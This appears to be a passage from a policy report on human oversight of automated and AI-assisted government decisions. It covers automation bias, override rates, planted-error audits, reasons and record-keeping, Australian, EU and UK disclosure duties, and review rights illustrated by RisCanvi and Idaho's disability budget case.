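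Other experiments indicate what affects over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an estimated 8.3 per cent of cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect AI advice on an identification task, compared with 18.2 per cent of the general public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort. This finding supports the objection to software that requires an explanation only from officials who disagree with its advice.

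The form of the advice can matter even more. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) asked people to choose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. Some received a conventional AI recommendation with an explanation. Others used "Evaluative AI", an approach that sets out evidence for and against the options and leaves the choice to the user. When the AI was wrong, people in the second group chose the correct provision 28 percentage points more often. The licensing office's tool could likewise list the evidence for and against an applicant's character without proposing an outcome.

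### Which older findings still apply

Much of the older research concerns alarms, scores and categories. A language model also gives the official a fluent explanation, which makes the advice seem more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out. If the model also drafts the refusal, an official who disagrees has to write her own decision. Studies of bare scores may therefore underestimate how often officials will accept a wrong draft, and the Dutch findings should not reassure an agency about to introduce a language model.

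Findings about bad overrides may not carry over to models that read the whole file either. Many come from American courts, where judges know things about a defendant that a simple risk score leaves out. An official using such a model has less information to add, except what she learns by speaking to the applicant. The research on workload and effort probably carries over better, because it describes how people behave when they are busy.

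Current models still make enough mistakes on benefit rules that officials' checking matters. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, which tests models on questions about SNAP, Claude Opus 5 has the highest score, at 77 per cent. As models improve, officials will see fewer errors and may find it harder to stay alert for them.

Short trials cannot show how people will use a tool after a year. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, in which use tended to decline.

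### How often officials depart from a tool

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, which publishes reports on technology and rights, the system scored each entry from 0 to 8, and the profile determined what help the person could apply for. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. People in the third profile were less likely to get help. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it.

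The rules made it difficult to change someone's profile, so a clerk who left a profile alone did not necessarily agree with it. In an official evaluation cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44 per cent of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Counting overrides would also have missed the discrepancies between the law and the algorithm that *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traced through the system's development.

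Prisons in Catalonia use the RisCanvi tool to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, harm themselves or be violent in prison. Staff interview each inmate at least every six months and enter their findings, and a statistical formula produces a risk level. About a hundred "validators" then decide whether that level is right. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an official saying that the validators' result matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". By that estimate, which is not a published count, validators departed from the tool in at most one case in twenty.

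That looks passive, given the tool's record. A 2014 report put its sensitivity at 77 per cent and its specificity at 57 per cent. In the usual meaning of those terms, RisCanvi gave a medium or high risk rating to 77 of every 100 inmates who reoffended, and a low risk rating to 57 of every 100 who did not. Since relatively few inmates reoffended, more than four in five of its medium or high ratings were wrong. The Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent offence* states that only 42.7 per cent of those rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. It seems to have confused the share of these ratings that were wrong with the share of non-reoffenders who received one, which was roughly 43 per cent.

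However, validators working alone might have done no better. Carlos Castillo, who has studied RisCanvi, writes in a profile for ICREA, a Catalan research institution, that the tool is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine-learning version on members of the public, students and practitioners in related fields, and professionals who use RisCanvi. Participants predicted more accurately with its help. Validators who usually agree with the tool may therefore be making a reasonable choice.

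The Catalan government has changed RisCanvi several times, so these studies do not all describe the same version. A 2025 article in the Catalan newspaper Ara, about violent prisoners whom the tool had not assessed, reported that another update was due that year. Agreement rates also leave out people the tool has not assessed. The same article reported that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

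American judges depart from their tools' advice much more often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, describes the first randomised field trial of a tool that advises judges on releasing defendants before trial. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. Despite these frequent overrides, their error rates across the trial's 1,891 cases did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no recommendation.

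Overrides can also be unfair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so a tool meant to reform bail increased racial disparities. This resembles the selective adherence in the Dutch experiment. An agency should therefore compare override rates across demographic groups as well as across officials.

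### Why a low override rate proves little

Take an invented example. A tool makes recommendations in 20,000 cases a year, and officials overrule it in 0.6 per cent of them, which is 120 cases. The result depends on the tool's error rate and on which recommendations the officials overrule:

| Invented scenario | Tool's errors | Effect of the 120 overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is wrong in 5% of cases and every override is right | 1,000 | 120 corrected | 880 |
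| Tool is wrong in 5% of cases and half the overrides replace a correct result | 1,000 | 60 corrected, 60 added | 1,000 |
| Tool is wrong in 0.5% of cases and officials find every error | 100 | 100 corrected, 20 added | 20 |

In the first scenario, every override is right, but officials still miss 88 per cent of the errors. In the second, their involvement adds nothing of value. In the third, they do an excellent job. The override rate is the same in all three, so a low rate proves neither that the tool is good nor that the officials are passive.

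Managers should not set a target for overrides either. Green notes that some European and British guidance warns that an agency may in effect be automating its decisions if officials agree with the tool too often. A high rate of agreement is a good reason to investigate. But if staff must overrule 5 per cent of recommendations, they will do so even when fewer are wrong, and some applicants will lose a correct result.

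### A random audit and planted errors

The first test estimates how often the tool is wrong. The agency picks 60 of the 20,000 cases at random and gives the files to an experienced delegate, who decides each one without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. Someone else then compares the results. If the tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the sample has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of containing at least one error, and will contain three on average.

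A sample of 60 cases can reveal a common problem but gives only a rough estimate of how often it occurs. Three errors in the sample would be consistent with a true error rate from about 1 to 14 per cent. To measure a 5 per cent rate to within one percentage point, the agency would need roughly 1,800 cases. Rare faults are also easy to miss, since one that affects one case in a thousand would appear in only about 6 per cent of such samples.

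The sample must include cases in which officials agreed with the tool. In the first invented scenario, these cases contain all 880 remaining errors, so an agency that reviewed only the overrides would miss every one. Agencies may be tempted to do that because overrides already come with written explanations.

The second test measures what officials do when the tool is wrong. The agency creates recommendations that it knows are wrong, as Gosciak and colleagues did with their caseworkers. It can put 100 of them into the ordinary queue, attached to invented or closed files, and intercept the decisions so that no real person receives one. Staff should know that such tests take place but not when. The agency should count an error as caught only if the official's final decision corrects it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) warns that reviewers may fail to correct an error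 even after an AI has flagged it.

If officials catch 30 of the 100 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 30 per cent, with a plausible range of about 22 to 40 per cent to allow for chance. This assumes the agency has spread the files across many officials. If only two people handled all 100 files, the result would mainly reflect how those two work.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, people did far better when the AI's wrong answer was out of scope than when it narrowly missed the correct provision. The agency also needs to check how officials treat correct recommendations, because an official who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

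In the first scenario, officials caught at most 120 of 1,000 real errors, or 12 per cent, well below the 30 per cent they caught in the planted test. The planted errors may have been too obvious, or staff may have guessed that they were being tested. Alternatively, the tool's true error rate might be nearer 2 per cent, in which case 120 corrections would be 30 per cent of its 400 errors. A larger random audit would help the agency decide which explanation is right.

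Neither test works well for discretionary decisions that have several defensible outcomes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) suggests another approach, testing whether different scores change decisions about the same person. The licensing office could give ten delegates the file of the applicant with the old theft conviction, showing five of them a favourable score and the other five an unfavourable one. If the first five would license her and the others would refuse, the score has probably decided the case. A real test would need many more files and delegates, because ten people might divide this way by chance.

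### Green's case against relying on human oversight

An agency whose officials catch 30 per cent of planted errors may want to train them better. Green thinks that training can help but will not solve the problem. Green surveys 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" involvement. Green argues that they all assume people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence contradicts this assumption.

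Agencies often buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Studies that Green cites found that training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. When people changed an algorithm's prediction, they usually made it less accurate.

Green's second argument is that oversight rules can legitimise bad tools. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court was worried about errors and bias in such scores but relied on judges to deal with them. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it has to be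 good enough for that purpose.

Oversight also gives an agency somebody to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A qualitative study by Martínez Cristóbal similarly argues that the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act fails in practice, partly because a defensive civil service culture leads officials to disregard their own judgement.

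Green would make agencies justify a tool before they use it. They would have to show that it is reliable and suits the decision, and demonstrate through experiments with practitioners that officials can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve it. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, Green would leave the decision entirely to people.

Later research supports only some of this. *Man and machine* finds no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk tools, and notes that one tool's influence on sentencing in Virginia fell over time. In a study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked. Green also acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. But the court trial found no significant benefit from giving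 judges the tool, which supports Green's argument that agencies should have to prove such a benefit.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, concludes that human discretion can add information from students that an algorithm lacks, but can also introduce bias. This suggests that the quality of overrides depends on who makes them and what they know. Removing the override, as the Australian government did in aged care, prevents bad overrides, but someone else then has to find any errors in the tool's results.

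A legal reply is that accuracy is only one reason for having an official decide. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives individual justice and legitimacy as other reasons. Researchers can check whether a released prisoner reoffended, but no later event shows whether an applicant was a "fit and proper person" on the day she applied. A delegate who licenses her despite a poor score, because eight years of honest work seem more important, is exercising the power the Act gave the delegate rather than making a prediction that turned out wrong.

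This reply justifies keeping the official but not the tool. Green is right that an official's presence cannot make a bad tool acceptable, and the licensing office could go back to deciding from the file alone. If officials catch fewer than half of the planted errors, better training is worth trying, but the office should not rely on officials to make up for a tool that is often wrong.

### A short audit routine

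The licensing office could test its process as follows:

1. **Before launch,** run the planted-error test on the officials who will use the tool, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who work without it. Set in advance the results that would lead the office to change or withdraw the tool.
2. **Every month,** calculate the override rate for each type of case, official and group of applicants. Investigate sudden changes and large differences, but do not set a target.
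3. **Every quarter,** have an experienced delegate decide 60 random cases again without seeing the earlier results. Add a separate sample of overrides to find out whether they improved the decisions.
4. **Twice a year,** plant some wrong recommendations among correct ones. Use the results to improve the software, workloads and training before considering any individual's performance.
5. **After an update to the tool,** repeat the planted-error test, because officials may respond differently to a new model or screen.
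6. **Whenever the Act, a legal instrument or an important court ruling changes,** compare each step of the process with the current law before the change takes effect. Then audit a fresh sample against the Act itself, not against business rules that may be out of date, as they were in the job-seeker system.

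## Notice, reasons and records

The licensing office can use an audit to measure how often its delegates make mistakes, but a refused applicant will probably never see the results. She has to work out from the letter she receives whether something went wrong in her case. If the letter contains nothing useful, she cannot tell a reviewer where to look, and if the office kept poor records, the reviewer may not find the mistake either.

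In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli discusses an imaginary case based on real events in the Netherlands. A restaurant owner applies for a pandemic bonus on a government website. The last page tells her that she does not qualify, gives no reason, and does not let her correct the form or submit it again. When she asks the office about it, she learns that this page was a formal refusal. Conticelli points out that nobody will ever know whether she lost the money because of a clerical mistake.

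### One refusal letter, written twice

The restaurant owner did not get reasons, which explain why the decision-maker reached this result in this case. An agency that uses a program should also give people notice that it did so, and a general account of how the program works. A letter that contains only notice and a general account can easily look complete. Suppose the licensing office sends this one to the applicant with the old theft conviction:

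> Your application for a driving instructor's licence was unsuccessful. We use an assessment system that compares each applicant's criminal history, driving record and qualifications with our licensing policy. An authorised officer reviewed the result. You do not meet the requirement to be a fit and proper person.

The letter may be entirely accurate, but the office could send it to every applicant it considers unfit, because nothing in it depends on her file. A better version would read:

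> I have decided to refuse your application. A computer program summarised your file and recommended refusal. It does not read attachments, so I read your letter and your manager's reference myself. You have the driving experience and training that the Act requires, but I am not satisfied that you are a fit and proper person. Eight years ago a court convicted you of stealing from the shop where you worked. Our policy is normally to refuse anyone with a dishonesty conviction in the past ten years, and I considered making an exception. You were nineteen at the time, and your present manager has trusted you with the day's takings for five years. But in your letter you blame the shop for leaving the money unlocked. Instructors take payments from learners and are often alone with them. I gave your failure to accept responsibility more weight than the reference.

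The letter should end by telling her how to seek a review. She may still find the decision harsh, but she will know what to argue. For instance, she could explain that the delegate misread her letter, or send a copy of the apology she wrote to the shop's owner.

Even if the office published every rule in the software, the applicant would learn only why the program recommended refusal. The rules would not explain the delegate's decision, because she had to decide for herself and relied on a letter that the program never processed. A general account of the program is still useful to an advocate, who can see in fifty refusals that the program does not process attachments and ask whether the delegates opened them.

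The distinction matters less if the Act leaves no discretion. When a program refuses someone because her driver licence is suspended, the rule and the date of the suspension are the reasons.

In *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986), the High Court of Australia held that the common law does not generally require officials to give reasons for their decisions. Statutes often do require them. Under section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, people affected by many federal decisions can request a written statement of reasons. The statement must set out the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision, so a description of the software would not be enough.

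### What the agency should keep

The letter is a summary, and a reviewer may need to reconstruct what happened behind it. For each decision the licensing office should keep the following:

| Record | In the licensing office | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The form, the criminal record check and the attachments, as they stood that day | Whether the program worked from wrong or missing facts |
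| Version of the program and rules | The model, its settings and instructions, and the policy then in force | Whether a fault discovered later affected this case |
| Output | The recommendation and the whole draft refusal | What the program advised at the time |
| What the official saw | The screens and documents she opened | Whether she had the reference in front of her |
| What she changed | The draft and the signed letter, side by side | Whether she did more than correct the spelling |
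| Why | Her own note on the conviction, the reference and the policy | Whether she weighed them |

With a simple rules-based program, the office could recreate the output from the data and the right version of the rules. A language model may produce a different output for the same request the next day, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks. The office therefore has to save the model's output.

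The delegate should write the note on her reasons herself when she decides. A language model could produce a convincing note in seconds, but that note would not be evidence of what she thought.

The office should keep these records longer than the time limit for seeking a review. Faults can go unnoticed for years, as they did at Revenue NSW and in the job-seeker system. An agency that deleted its records after six months could not identify the people such a fault had affected.

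### When the record is missing

Suppose the applicant goes to court and argues that the delegate ignored her reference. The delegate has since decided thousands of applications and cannot remember this one. The system kept only the recommendation, the delegate's name and the time the delegate clicked "Confirm".

The delegate can testify that she always reads references, and the court may believe her. An applicant normally has to prove the error, and in *Mehrara* the Canadian court presumed that the officer had considered all the evidence. But the presumption can be rebutted. In *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Yusuf* (2001), the High Court of Australia accepted that if a tribunal has to set out its findings and does not mention a matter, a court may infer that the tribunal did not consider it material. If the delegate's statement of reasons does not mention the reference,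 the court could infer that she gave it no weight. The office would have no note or log to rebut that inference, and its lawyer could not invent a reason for her afterwards. Its claim that she exercised her judgement would probably fail, even if she had read the reference carefully.

Sometimes the surviving record contradicts the claim, as when it shows that a job seeker's payment stopped the moment an official recorded a failure.

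Missing records can also help the agency. Chinook's daily deletions, for example, left applicants with little evidence of what the software had displayed. An agency may therefore be better off with no record than with a damaging one, so Parliament has good reason to require the records by law.

### Australia's privacy-policy duty

From 10 December 2026, Australian federal agencies and many businesses must describe certain uses of computer programs in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a program uses someone's personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests. The policy must give:

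- the kinds of personal information that the program uses;
- the kinds of decisions that it makes alone;
- the kinds of decisions that it substantially and directly helps a person to make.

The duty covers decisions made from that date, even if the program is much older, according to *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the federal privacy regulator. In May 2026 OAIC consulted on what the new words mean. According to its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), the duty applies to a spreadsheet formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline if the score is a key factor in whose call staff take first, but not to a formula that only works out someone's age from a date of birth.

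OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) announced that the regulator had released its final guidance on 30 September. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that the duty may still apply when a person approves the decision, depending on how heavily she relies on the program's output, whether she can override it and how closely the program fits into the process. The licensing office would therefore have to disclose its recommendation tool even though a delegate makes every decision. In this respect the Australian duty reaches further than Article 22 in Europe or its British replacement.

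However, the duty requires much less of the agency. OAIC acknowledges that it gives people no right to individual notice, to request information or to contest a decision. The applicant would have to find the privacy policy and guess which sentence applies to her. A sentence such as "We use criminal history to help assess licence applications" might well be enough to comply. Agencies do not have to publish source code, and commercially confidential information is exempt. The law firm JWS (2025) notes that the regulator can issue infringement and compliance notices over a deficient policy, and that civil penalties apply, but these measures do not give an applicant the reasons for a particular refusal.

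State rules can be more demanding. Since 1 July 2026, Western Australia has required the bodies it regulates to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how the automation works and let people ask for human intervention. Victoria's regulator, OVIC, expects agencies to disclose the general purpose and operation of AI systems that affect people, including systems that only contribute to an earlier step. Its *Public transparency when using AI and automated systems* (2025) adds that an AI system should identify itself when it deals directly with the public.

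Freedom of information law already required federal agencies to publish the operational information they use to make decisions. In October 2025, the OAIC checked the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions. Only 17 per cent, or about four agencies, disclosed in their operational information that they did so. Another 9 per cent were probably automating decisions without disclosing it there, and the OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 74 per cent were automating decisions. Some of those may not use their authority, but the public has no way of knowing. A new duty to publish will achieve little if agencies treat it the same way.

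### Rights to information in the UK and the EU

Article 22C of the UK's data protection law requires that individuals receive information about the automated decision itself, which is more than a privacy policy gives them. But the article does not specify what the information must contain, so an agency could argue that notice and a general account are enough. It also does not apply if an official was meaningfully involved in the decision.

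The Court of Justice of the European Union was more specific in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she could not afford it. The credit agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

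CK relied on her right under the GDPR to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the program actually applied to her data, in a form that she can understand. The program's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

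A benefits agency could use this approach to tell the father who needs a washing machine that the program would have approved his grant if he had not received one last year. This explanation is clear and easy to check, but he cannot undo last year's grant. It tells him how the program reached its result, but he also needs to know whether anyone considered his daughter's illness and why the agency thinks the refusal is justified.

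The ruling interprets the right only for solely automated decisions. It also requires less disclosure than an expert in the Austrian case had recommended. The expert proposed giving CK the formula, the value for each factor and a year of scores calculated under the same rule, so that she could check the explanation. Her own score gave her good reason to want this. Someone in her position may need a regulator or court to compare the explanation with the agency's records.

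### Trade secrets and fraud checks

The credit agency had refused to tell CK more because its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. This lets an independent body test the claim without the company having to reveal its method to competitors.

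Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, had gone further in 2019. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Teachers complained that it had ignored their preferences and sent some to distant provinces, while lower-ranked colleagues received posts nearer home. The ministry could not give them an adequate explanation.

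Italy's Council of State did not object to the use of an algorithm. Conticelli notes that Italian courts regard automation as consistent with the constitutional principle of sound administration because it makes public bodies more efficient. But in judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council held that the algorithm had to be "knowable". People should be able to learn who designed it, how it reaches a decision, what priorities it follows and what data it uses, in language that they and a judge can understand. In judgment 8472, in December, the Council added that a human must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it. It also dismissed the suppliers' claim to confidentiality, reasoning that a company which provides a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

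The Italian position is better for public decisions because a teacher can't switch education ministries the way a customer can switch mobile phone companies. Some suppliers may charge more or refuse to bid, so the agency should settle disclosure terms in the contract, before it depends on the tool. At a minimum, the supplier should agree that applicants can learn which facts counted against them and that reviewers and courts can examine everything else.

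The teachers' case was also fairly easy to explain. Their rankings, preferences and the vacancies were supposed to determine the result, so a clear explanation of how the algorithm applied to a teacher's own data would have given most of the reasons. A similar explanation would not give most of the reasons for a decision about whether someone is a fit and proper person.

Fraud prevention is a stronger ground for secrecy than a supplier's commercial interests. If a benefits agency published that it never checks claims below $400, fraudulent claimants would keep their claims below that amount. The agency can reasonably keep such thresholds from the public, though not from a reviewer or court. But a fraud tool only indicates where to look, and an official then has to find out whether anything is wrong. If she refuses a claim because the bank statement shows undeclared wages, she can tell the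 claimant so without revealing why the agency examined that claim. If she cannot justify the refusal without mentioning the tool's warning, she has probably relied on the warning instead of evidence of fraud.

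## Providing review by a human

A clear refusal letter does little to help the father who needs a washing machine unless he can take it to somebody with the power to change the decision. In Idaho, disabled people could challenge cuts based on a computer-generated budget, but the hearing officer had no power to raise it. In June 2026, committees of the Law Society of New South Wales argued that people affected by automated decisions need to know whether a decision can be reviewed, when they must act by and what to do next, according to the society's journal, LSJ.

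### The ladder of review

Suppose the program refused the father's grant because he had received one last year, and no official was involved. In Australia he might have five ways to challenge the refusal:

| Stage | Who decides | What they may change | Likely time | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | An official in the same office | The result, if the law lets her replace it | Days | A policy that the office believes is right |
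| Internal review | Another officer of the agency | The whole decision | Weeks | The agency's own reading of the Act |
| Merits review | An independent tribunal | The whole decision | Often more than a year | Decisions that no statute makes reviewable |
| Judicial review | A court | It can set aside an unlawful decision | Months or longer | A harsh but lawful refusal |
| Complaint | An ombudsman | Nothing directly, but it can recommend changes | Weeks, or many months for a full investigation | An agency that rejects its advice |

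Only the quick check is likely to help before the family runs out of clean sheets. An official opens the application, reads the father's explanation, and either pays him or leaves the refusal in place. To pay him, she needs a legal power to replace the program's decision. The Attorney-General's Department discussed several versions of this power, including one limited to incorrect decisions and another that also covers undesirable ones. The narrower version would suit a pension that depends only on age, but, like the "not correct" test in aged care, it might not help the father. The check should not take away his other rights, so the time limit for internal review should run from the result of the check.

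Internal review usually goes to a more senior officer. She can reconsider the whole decision, but she works under the same policy as the people who set up the program, and probably with the same legal advice. If the agency has misread the Act, she may well repeat the mistake.

A tribunal is independent but slow. Andrew Wallace (2026), an opposition member of parliament, said in his August speech *Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026* that the federal Administrative Review Tribunal had more than 131,000 cases on hand at the end of May, about twice as many as five years earlier, and was finishing 43 per cent of applications within a year. These figures cover every kind of case, so a dispute over a small grant may move faster. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the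 workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, which may be adding to the tribunal's backlog.

The tribunal may be able to review the program's refusal even if the program had no authority to refuse him. In a 1979 customs case involving Brian Lawlor Automotive, the Federal Court held that the tribunal's predecessor could review a decision that an official had no power to make. The same reasoning should cover a program's refusal, although the majority's view in *Pintarich* of what counts as a decision leaves some doubt.

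Even if the father won in court, the same program could refuse him again. The loser also usually pays the winner's legal costs, which is a large risk when $1,500 is at stake. A complaint to the ombudsman is free and can expose a fault that affects thousands of people. But the government can decline to act on the result, as it did when it merely noted the recommendation for an override in aged care.

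### What a reviewer needs

Above all, the reviewer needs the power to change the result. If she can only send the case back, the applicant still depends on the people or program that first refused him. She should also be independent of the first decision, which means at a minimum that she did not make it, does not report to whoever did, and has no target for how many refusals to uphold.

The human reviewer should have the whole file, including the attachments and the program's output, because a summary written by the same program may leave out whatever it missed the first time.

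She also has to accept new evidence. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) use the example of a program that decides whether treatment is medically necessary. They argue that a person must be able to prove necessity using relevant factors that the program left out. The father could then send a letter from his daughter's doctor, even if the program has no field for it.

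Finally, the reviewer has to make her own judgement. Landau and colleagues want agencies to be able to reproduce a challenged decision from the same inputs, which is a good way to find out what happened. If somebody mistyped the father's income, correcting the figure and recalculating may settle the matter. But if the data were accurate, running the program again will produce the same refusal. A language model might produce a different answer the second time, but that would not be reconsideration either. The reviewer still has to decide whether the daughter's illness justifies a second grant.

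The UK's right to human intervention, in Article 22C, meets some of these standards. It falls between the quick check and internal review, because the organisation that made the decision provides the person who intervenes. In its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates Article 22C, the Information Commissioner's Office expects reviewers to weigh a system's recommendation instead of applying it routinely, to consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and to have the authority and competence to disagree. It also advises organisations to record who asked for intervention and whether the decision changed, and to reconsider a system if they regularly change its decisions.

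Article 22C itself does not set a deadline for the review, suspend the decision in the meantime, or require the reviewer to be independent of the first decision. The right to review does not apply if an official was meaningfully involved from the start. British benefit claimants therefore still need the ordinary route of reconsideration by the department followed by an appeal to an independent tribunal.

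### Idaho's disability budgets

The United States Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit that a person is entitled to as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because a recipient might otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) allowed officials to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing later, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. The court in *Mathews* also set out three factors for deciding how much process is due:

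- how much the person stands to lose;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

*K.W. v. Armstrong* applied these factors to a computer program. Idaho pays for services that let adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state health department set each person's annual budget. An assessor visited the person, filled in a six-page inventory of needs and entered the answers into a program, which adjusted a fixed starting amount. One plaintiff's budget for 2011–12 started at $24,476.75. The program subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

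When the department built the tool, it started with 3,512 people's records but could use only 733 because the rest had errors or gaps. Its own staff estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 per cent of people. At one time a human could reconsider the tool's figure, and 62 per cent of budgets rose after reconsideration, but the department then abolished this step.

The remaining process was hard to use. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined those words, and the department did not explain its refusals. At a later hearing, the officer could confirm a decision about the person's services or send it back, but could not change the budget. The department also kept the assessment's scoring booklet out of hearings because the publisher wanted to protect its copyright and keep the questions confidential. Without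 the booklet, people could not prove a scoring mistake, even though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

Many people also needed help to appeal. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, testified that preparing a case took hours and that none of her clients could do it alone. When a lawyer asked how the department made sure that appeals were filed for people who had no family, guardian or willing volunteer, a program manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

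Chief Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that this process violated the Constitution. People had a great deal to lose and the risk of error was high, while written standards would cost something but could also save money by making hearings quicker. The court gave the department 90 days to submit plans to:

- find a suitable representative for every participant before confirming a cut;
- let participants use the scoring booklet in appeals;
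- define "health and safety";
- improve the tool and test it regularly.

Winmill also rejected the department's third draft of its budget notice. The draft would have let an assessor tick a box to show she had "verified" a change in someone's needs without explaining how.

The judge treated the tool's unreliability as a violation in its own right, so a better appeal process would not have been enough. The court expected the department to find out how often the tool was wrong, though it did not demand a perfect tool. The department had never checked how many people received too little, and it later followed legal advice to stop its plans for testing because of the lawsuit.

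The parties settled in 2016. The agreement lets participants copy their assessment material, including the scoring book, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. But *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case summary by the ACLU of Idaho, which has worked on the lawsuit, states that Idaho has yet to introduce a fair new system. Idaho considered a replacement assessment whose publisher did not let participants see the manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, and especially during appeals, "defies logic", as the ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up work on the new system.

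Australia's Constitution has no due process clause, but the *Mathews* factors are useful to anyone designing a review process. Applying them means estimating how often the first decision is wrong before choosing how much review to provide.

### Who should have to ask

Most reviews begin with a request. Consider the effect in a hypothetical program that refuses 10,000 hardship grants a year, where 1,500 of the refusals are clearly wrong because they rely on a false fact or ignore important evidence. If 8 per cent of the wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, and reviewers correct three-quarters of the wrong decisions they see, 90 wrong refusals are corrected and the other 1,410, or 94 per cent, remain.

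| Arrangement | Wrong refusals corrected | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|
| 8% ask, and reviewers correct three-quarters | 90 | 1,410 |
| 8% ask, and reviewers correct all of them | 120 | 1,380 |
| 16% ask, and reviewers correct three-quarters | 180 | 1,320 |
| An official checks every refusal and corrects 40% of the wrong ones, then 8% of the rest ask | 654 | 846 |

Better reviewers barely change the total because most mistakes never reach them. Checking every refusal helps far more, even if the officials miss most of the errors, but it takes more time. At ten minutes each, 10,000 checks would take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one official. Reviews on request would take 920 hours if each took two hours and 4 per cent of the people with correct refusals also asked for one.

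The consultation paper by the Attorney-General's Department includes an option, similar to the one Brennan and colleagues proposed, for programs to refer every potentially adverse decision in sensitive areas to a person. The department points out that this would add cost and delay without helping anyone if the law leaves no discretion and a human could not change the outcome. That is a good reason not to check every refusal of a pension to someone who is plainly too young, but it does not apply to the hardship grant, where an official could choose to pay. Agencies should therefore have a person check every refusal that involves judgement, and every decision that stops someone's income, before it takes effect.

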